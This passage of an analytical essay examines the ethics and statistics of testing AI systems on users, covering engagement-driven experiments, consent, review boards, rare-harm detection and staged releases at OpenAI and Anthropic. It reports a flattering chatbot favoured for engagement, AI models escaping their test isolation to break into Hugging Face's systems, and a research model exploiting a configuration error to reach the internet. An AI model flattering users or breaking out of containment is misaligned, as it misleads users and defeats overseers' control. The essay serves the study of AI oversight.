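Critics of company experiments object that they often serve the company at users' expense. The GPT-4o case supports this objection, since OpenAI counted daily return visits in favour of the flattering version. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with users, and some complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A former data scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified in 2026 that the company often put its main measures of use ahead of safety features that threatened them, according to Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026).

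Companies can reply that people return to products that help them, as an OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Meyer replies that the fault lies in the goal and not in the experiment, because a company can pursue the same goal without testing anything. She also cites an example of tests that served users, in which Riot Games ran randomized experiments to find out what reduces harassment among players of its online game League of Legends.

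Meyer overlooks that testing makes a company better at reaching its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. Suppose a company makes ten updates and each time chooses between a plain version and a flattering one that brings users back more often. If managers guess, they will pick the flattering version about five times. If they run reliable A/B tests and count only return visits, they will pick it all ten times. A company that measures only engagement may therefore harm its users more by testing than by guessing. The duty to compare makes sense only if the comparison includes an outcome that matters to users and a bad result on that outcome can stop the release.

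### Terms of service in place of consent

Most people don't read policies like the one Facebook relied on for consent, and those who do don't learn which experiment they are in, what it might do to them or how to leave it. Such a policy gives the company a legal defence but does little of what consent is supposed to do.

A company relies on the same terms of service when it releases an untested product to everyone, and it can cite this as a reason not to ask for separate consent to an experiment. This is a good reason when the test compares two menu layouts. It is weaker when the test could affect someone's mood, health or relationships, because the terms are then a poor basis for the general release too.

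OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try models early offers a partial solution. The company could invite people to join a standing group of testers, explain the kinds of changes they might see, and randomly assign half of them to each new version. The comparison would be fair within the group, but its results might not apply to people who never volunteer, such as some of those who use a chatbot for comfort late at night. Once the volunteers had shown no sign of harm, the company could extend the test to a small random sample of other users, with a notice and a way to switch back.

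### Results that stay inside the company

A company can also hide what it learns. In November 2025, American school districts suing Meta and other platforms filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that draws on internal documents about Project Mercury. In this 2020 study, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the documents record that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others.

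The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the research, dismissed the result internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege, in a passage quoted by Legal Reader, that Meta never publicly disclosed the results.

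Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations. The documents were not public when the brief became known. In August 2026, at a trial of claims by 29 state attorneys general, Instagram head Adam Mosseri denied that Meta had intentionally withheld key information (MLex, 2026).

Meta's criticism of the method may be right. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read for years that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also too short to show lasting effects. But these flaws are reasons to run a better study. Meta could have asked a second group to give up another app for a week, to see how much of the improvement came from expectation. It could also have changed one feature, such as visible counts of likes, for a randomly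 chosen group of users. Meyer's view that a company with inconclusive evidence of harm must try to find out the truth applies here, whatever a court decides about the other allegations.

Companies understandably fear publishing their research. Facebook faced outrage in 2014 because it published an experiment on its users, and plaintiffs now use Meta's own research against it. A manager might conclude that it is safest never to study harm. When publication is voluntary, a company that studies harm and reports its findings suffers more than one that does no such research. A publication rule for every large company would remove most of that disadvantage. It could require each company to register its tests of wellbeing before they start and publish a summary within a fixed time, leaving out trade secrets.

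The Zurich study raises the opposite worry, that publication can reward misconduct. The forum's moderators asked the university to block publication, and the university first replied that this would be disproportionate given the importance of the findings. The researchers later decided not to publish. Withholding a journal article is a reasonable penalty, but the forum's users are still entitled to know what the researchers did to them and what they found. A plain report could tell them this without giving the researchers credit for a publication.

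### Who should review company experiments

Companies usually do not need an ethics committee's approval to experiment on their own users. A committee could not examine every test at a company that runs 10,000 a year, but most of those tests concern things such as layout and loading speed. If a short questionnaire cleared 98% of the 10,000, the committee would have 200 left to review, or about four a week.

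Some companies, including Microsoft and Meta, have set up internal boards. Meyer points out that insiders share a company's outlook and its interest in going ahead, and she wants boards to include outsiders and members of the public who would be affected. She also wants companies to test different kinds of boards against one another, and against having no board, to find out which work.

An ethics framework written for company A/B tests suggests a review board with both company and outside members, which would publish its reasoning at least on request. To prevent delays, the company members could approve a test alone if they all agree and the outside members take too long. That exception is too generous for a risky test, since the company could send the outside members a complicated proposal and wait for the deadline to pass. It would be safer to let company members act alone only on tests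 that the outside members have already agreed to treat as routine.

The framework adapts four principles from medical ethics: respecting people's choices, treating them fairly, avoiding harm and benefiting them. It focuses particularly on changes to hidden algorithms, which users are less able to notice than changes in design. Before a test, staff would answer 15 questions on topics such as risks, consent and differences between groups, and record the answers on a short "A/B Test Card". The framework also proposes paying people who take part in riskier tests, which would require telling them about the test. These measures are voluntary and go beyond legal requirements.

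Its recommendation that companies exclude members of vulnerable groups from experiments, as many medical trials do, could backfire. A drug company usually cannot then sell the drug as if it had tested it on everyone, but a chatbot company can release its new model to all users the next day. Lonely or distressed people would then first use the model at full release, with no control group for comparison. A company that excludes such users from its tests should keep them on the old version until it has other evidence that the new one is safe, such as a supervised study with volunteers.

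Even an outside committee needs some control over a study after giving its advice. Retraction Watch learned that the Zurich team had not followed its ethics committee's recommendations. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee plans to review future studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. A company board's advice would be just as easy to ignore unless the board had the power to stop a test.

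### The DETOUR Act and the untested release

American senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced the DETOUR Act, a bill about manipulative design on large online services, in 2019. As introduced, it would forbid services with more than 100 million users to divide people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. The services would also have to set up independent review boards and regularly disclose certain experiments.

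The consent rule would burden companies that test a model on users more than companies that release it untested. If the rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have needed consent from the small number of people in its A/B test, but it would not have needed consent from the 500 million who received the flattering model afterwards. A company could avoid the paperwork by skipping the test and releasing the model to everyone. The bill also forbids interfaces designed to undermine users' ability to choose freely, tested or not, but that ban would not clearly cover a chatbot that flatters people because its makers misjudged the training.

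The rule would still have prevented Facebook from running its emotional contagion experiment on people who didn't know about it, and it would make it harder for companies to refine addictive features by trial and error. Lawmakers could keep these benefits and remove the incentive to skip tests by applying the requirements to the change itself. For example, a company that planned to alter how a chatbot responds to people in distress would need outside review before testing or releasing the new version. If the reviewers found the risk low, the company could begin with a small random group of users, who would be notified and could easily return to the old version. Releasing the change to everyone without a comparison group would require stronger evidence of safety.

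## Harms that a randomized rollout cannot detect or contain

Suppose outside reviewers approve a new health chatbot, and the company first gives it to 5,000 randomly chosen users, who can return to the old version at any time. After a month, none of them has come to serious harm. A trial of 5,000 people is too small to show that the chatbot is safe to release to the company's other 100 million users.

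### What zero accidents can show

The rule of three gives the highest plausible rate of harm when nobody has been harmed. If each user has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore gives 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for samples of more than 30 people.

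If none of 5,000 users is injured, the upper 95% confidence limit on the injury rate is 6 in 10,000, so there could still be 60,000 injuries among 100 million users. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, the company would need about 300,000 users without an injury.

Detecting harms that also happen without the chatbot, such as emergency admissions, takes even more users, because the company has to compare two groups. By the formula used for the scribe trial, detecting a rise from one to two cases per 100,000 people takes about 2.4 million users in each arm. Penda's clinics could never have found that many patients. A large internet company could find that many users, but it usually doesn't know what happens to them after they close the app.

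*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If only one injured user in ten complains, 5,000 users without a complaint are compatible with 60 injuries per 10,000. Vague definitions also hide harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that drug researchers may define safety outcomes less precisely than benefits. Random mistakes in classifying cases usually make a real difference look smaller when they are equally common in both groups. A chatbot company would have this problem in measuring an outcome such as emotional dependence.

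A trial large enough to detect a rare harm also causes some cases of it. If a system injures 1 in 100,000 users, a first stage of 300,000 users would injure about three people. Running the trial may be acceptable if the alternative is 1,000 injuries at full release, but not if a single case could kill thousands.

### People in neither group

Comparing users who have the new version of an AI system with users who have the old one measures only what happens to users. Suppose a fraudster uses the new version of a writing assistant to compose letters from fake banks. Many of his victims have never used the assistant, so the comparison leaves out their losses. Those who do use it are equally likely to receive a letter whichever version they have, so losses rise equally in both groups and the comparison shows no difference.

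Some of the harms that most worry AI developers could fall on people who never used the product. These include three serious risks that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names in an essay of September 2026: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from the same month, concludes that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If some users attacked companies with Astra, a survey of users would not measure the harm to those companies.

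A lottery also doesn't keep such a model away from attackers. If 1% of accounts get access, someone who opens 200 accounts has an 87% chance of getting at least one that works. Attackers may also be too rare to appear in an early stage. If one user in ten million would use the model for a serious attack, a first stage of a million users has a 90% chance of including no such person, while a release to 100 million would include about ten. If the first stage did include one, the company would learn of the danger from the attack itself.

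An AI system can harm outsiders before its release, and no method of choosing the first users can prevent that. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during internal tests of its models' hacking ability, which the company ran with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

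Users' consent doesn't make it permissible to put other people at risk, just as a clinician cannot consent on behalf of her patients. Drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking them, but lawmakers set the rules for drivers, and compulsory insurance compensates many of the people they injure. Strangers have neither protection when a developer decides alone how much risk they should bear.

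Randomization can sometimes measure harm to outsiders if the harm stays local. A company could introduce delivery robots in a random half of 40 towns and count all injured pedestrians, whether or not they were customers. The same design would not work for online fraud, because a fraudster in one town can write to people anywhere.

### Effects that reach the control group

Some effects appear only when many people have a system, and then they reach everyone. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random 100 of them get an AI assistant that improves their applications. Of the 100 with the assistant, 15 (15%) find a job, compared with 85 (9.4%) of the other 900. The assistant seems to raise an applicant's chances by more than half. But if all 1,000 applicants had it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and each person's chance would be 10%, the same as before.

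General release of a chatbot that writes job application letters could leave applicants worse off. Employers who can no longer learn anything from the letters may rely more on personal contacts, which hurts applicants who have none. Similarly, if a tenth of pupils use a chatbot to write their essays, teachers may stop setting essays as homework for the whole class. All pupils would then get less practice, so comparing those who have the chatbot with those who don't would not show the loss.

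Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomizing whole communities. An employment agency could offer the assistant to nobody in some towns, to half of all applicants in others and to everyone in the rest. If each town has its own job market, researchers could see how many people gain at their neighbours' expense. But a country has only one national debate before an election, so researchers cannot divide it into separate groups with and without chatbots. Because the first stage is small, it limits such effects while it lasts but also reveals little about them.

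### Skills that fade after the trial

A three-month trial can also end long before a harm is large enough to detect. Suppose the clinicians in the sepsis trial recognise 80% of cases unaided, and each year of relying on the alert lowers this by four percentage points. Those with the alert would recognise 79% unaided by the end of the trial and 60% after five years. Detecting the one-point drop during the trial would take about 25,600 sepsis cases in each arm, more than the number of patients in the whole trial.

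Even a much larger trial would not reveal this loss in its main outcome, because patients may do better than before while the alert works. The harm comes when the software fails or when a patient has a form of sepsis that the model misses. To detect the loss, the hospital would have to test clinicians without the alert, for instance on simulated cases once a year.

It would also need people to compare them with. Once all 200 clinicians have the alert, their skills may decline together. A control group could continue for years, but if the alert saves lives, the hospital could hardly justify withholding it from those clinicians' patients for so long. The hospital might do better to test every clinician before the release and again each year, although this before-and-after comparison is weaker. New doctors may never acquire the skill at all, so the hospital could have them practise without the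 alert before they start to use it.

Dependence also makes a system harder to withdraw. The programmers in METR's study were already reluctant to work without AI. If a hospital discovers after five years that its staff have lost their skill, switching off the alert may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

### Steps that cannot be undone

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it hosted the model on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, loses that ability, because anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company also can't stage publication by lottery, because the first recipient can pass the file to everyone else.

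The earlier calculation in favour of comparing first assumed that the deployer could withdraw a bad system. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it, so a comparison run then would not protect anyone. The developer can still run the comparison on a hosted version before publication, and cancel publication if the result is bad. But the hosted version has the company's filters and monitoring, so its users' behaviour is a poor guide to what people would do with an unprotected copy. Testers have to remove the safeguards in a secure laboratory and test what the model can do without them.

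Even if a company can withdraw a model, the model may already have taken actions that nobody can reverse. If an AI agent deletes a customer's only records or emails a confidential file to a stranger, switching the agent off won't recover the records or make the file confidential again.

### What should come before a randomized stage

When the first stage itself could do unacceptable harm, a developer needs evidence it can get without releasing the system. Shadow mode can provide some of this evidence for a clinical tool. For a model that might help attackers, the developer can recruit vetted testers and give a random half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer built for the test. Comparing their results shows how much the model would help an attacker, without putting outsiders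 at risk if the tests are properly contained. But testers may be less skilled or less determined than real attackers, so their failure offers only limited reassurance.

The next step is a small stage under close supervision. In medicine, the surgeon Peter McCulloch, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues argued for this step with DECIDE-AI, a set of guidelines for reporting early clinical studies of AI. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes DECIDE-AI's four concerns: whether the system is useful in the clinic, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and how to prepare for a larger trial. Discovering in a large trial that clinicians misread a warning or that an update has broken a template costs more and exposes many more patients to the fault.

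*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, on software that helps choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, recommends much the same order as the hospital group's plan for its scribe. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* adds that researchers should record from the beginning how clinicians override or act on a model's advice, not wait until they have established its accuracy.

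A small stage cannot rule out rare harm, so the developer also has to decide how much harm it would accept at each stage. It can then use the rule of three to turn that limit into a schedule. Suppose a hospital limits the expected number of injuries in each stage to three, calculated at the highest plausible injury rate. After *n* patients without an injury, that rate is 3/*n*, so the next stage may include up to *n* more patients. The total can double at each stage, growing from 100 patients to more than 300,000 after twelve stages without an injury. With a limit of 30 expected injuries per stage, the hospital could reach that total in four stages.

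This method does not apply to the first 100 patients, whose protection depends on the earlier tests. It also rules out every stage, however small, when one event could kill thousands. In that case, the developer must have either safeguards that prevent the event or good evidence, from tests that expose no one to the system, that it will not happen.

### Release by review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading AI developers already release their most capable models in stages, but reviewers, not chance, decide when a model moves forward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

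| Stage | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access; teams of models try to break out of their isolated environment |
| Use by employees | Beforehand, tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors catch unsafe actions |
| Public release | Further safety tests, a study of alerts from internal use, and testing by outsiders |

The reviews led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

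Many developers tie such decisions to capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in the policies of nine companies. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, which Astra has reached for cybersecurity, safeguards must also be in place during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

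Anthropic has also delayed models at several stages. Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. According to Lotz (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable.

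In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers can change the odds of disaster through training, safeguards and their willingness to hold a model back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a good reason to review systems before release. Comparing users in a randomized rollout estimates the effect of a system as it is, while a reviewer who finds a weak safeguard can insist on a better one before anyone is exposed.

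Reviews also have weaknesses, because nobody can yet measure the largest risks well. Amodei proposes letting the government block releases through a defined process that avoids arbitrary judgments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Leaving the judgment to the company is worse, since the company gains from a release and outsiders bear much of the risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, company leaders made up its Safety Advisory Group, and executives could reject the group's advice.

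### Drawing lots within an approved stage

Once reviewers have approved a stage, a developer can assign early access by lottery to answer questions that the reviewers' tests leave open. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "learning from iterative deployment", but a release without a control group mostly reveals large and obvious faults. If OpenAI gave a new model to a random half of its approved first users, it could measure whether the model flatters people more, makes them more dependent or gives them worse advice than the old one.

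A developer could also randomize between two safeguards that reviewers consider equally protective. Suppose one misuse classifier wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate chemistry questions and another blocks 1%. About 2,300 such questions for each classifier would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The developer could then choose the one that wrongly blocks fewer questions from students and chemists.

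The same experiment could not show which classifier is better at stopping a terrorist, because the users would probably not include one. Hired testers would have to try to get past each classifier. The company also could not switch the classifier off for half its users to create a control group, even with their consent, because the people at risk would be outsiders. For the same reason, reviewers deciding whether to widen the release should not let good results among users make up for a failed misuse test.
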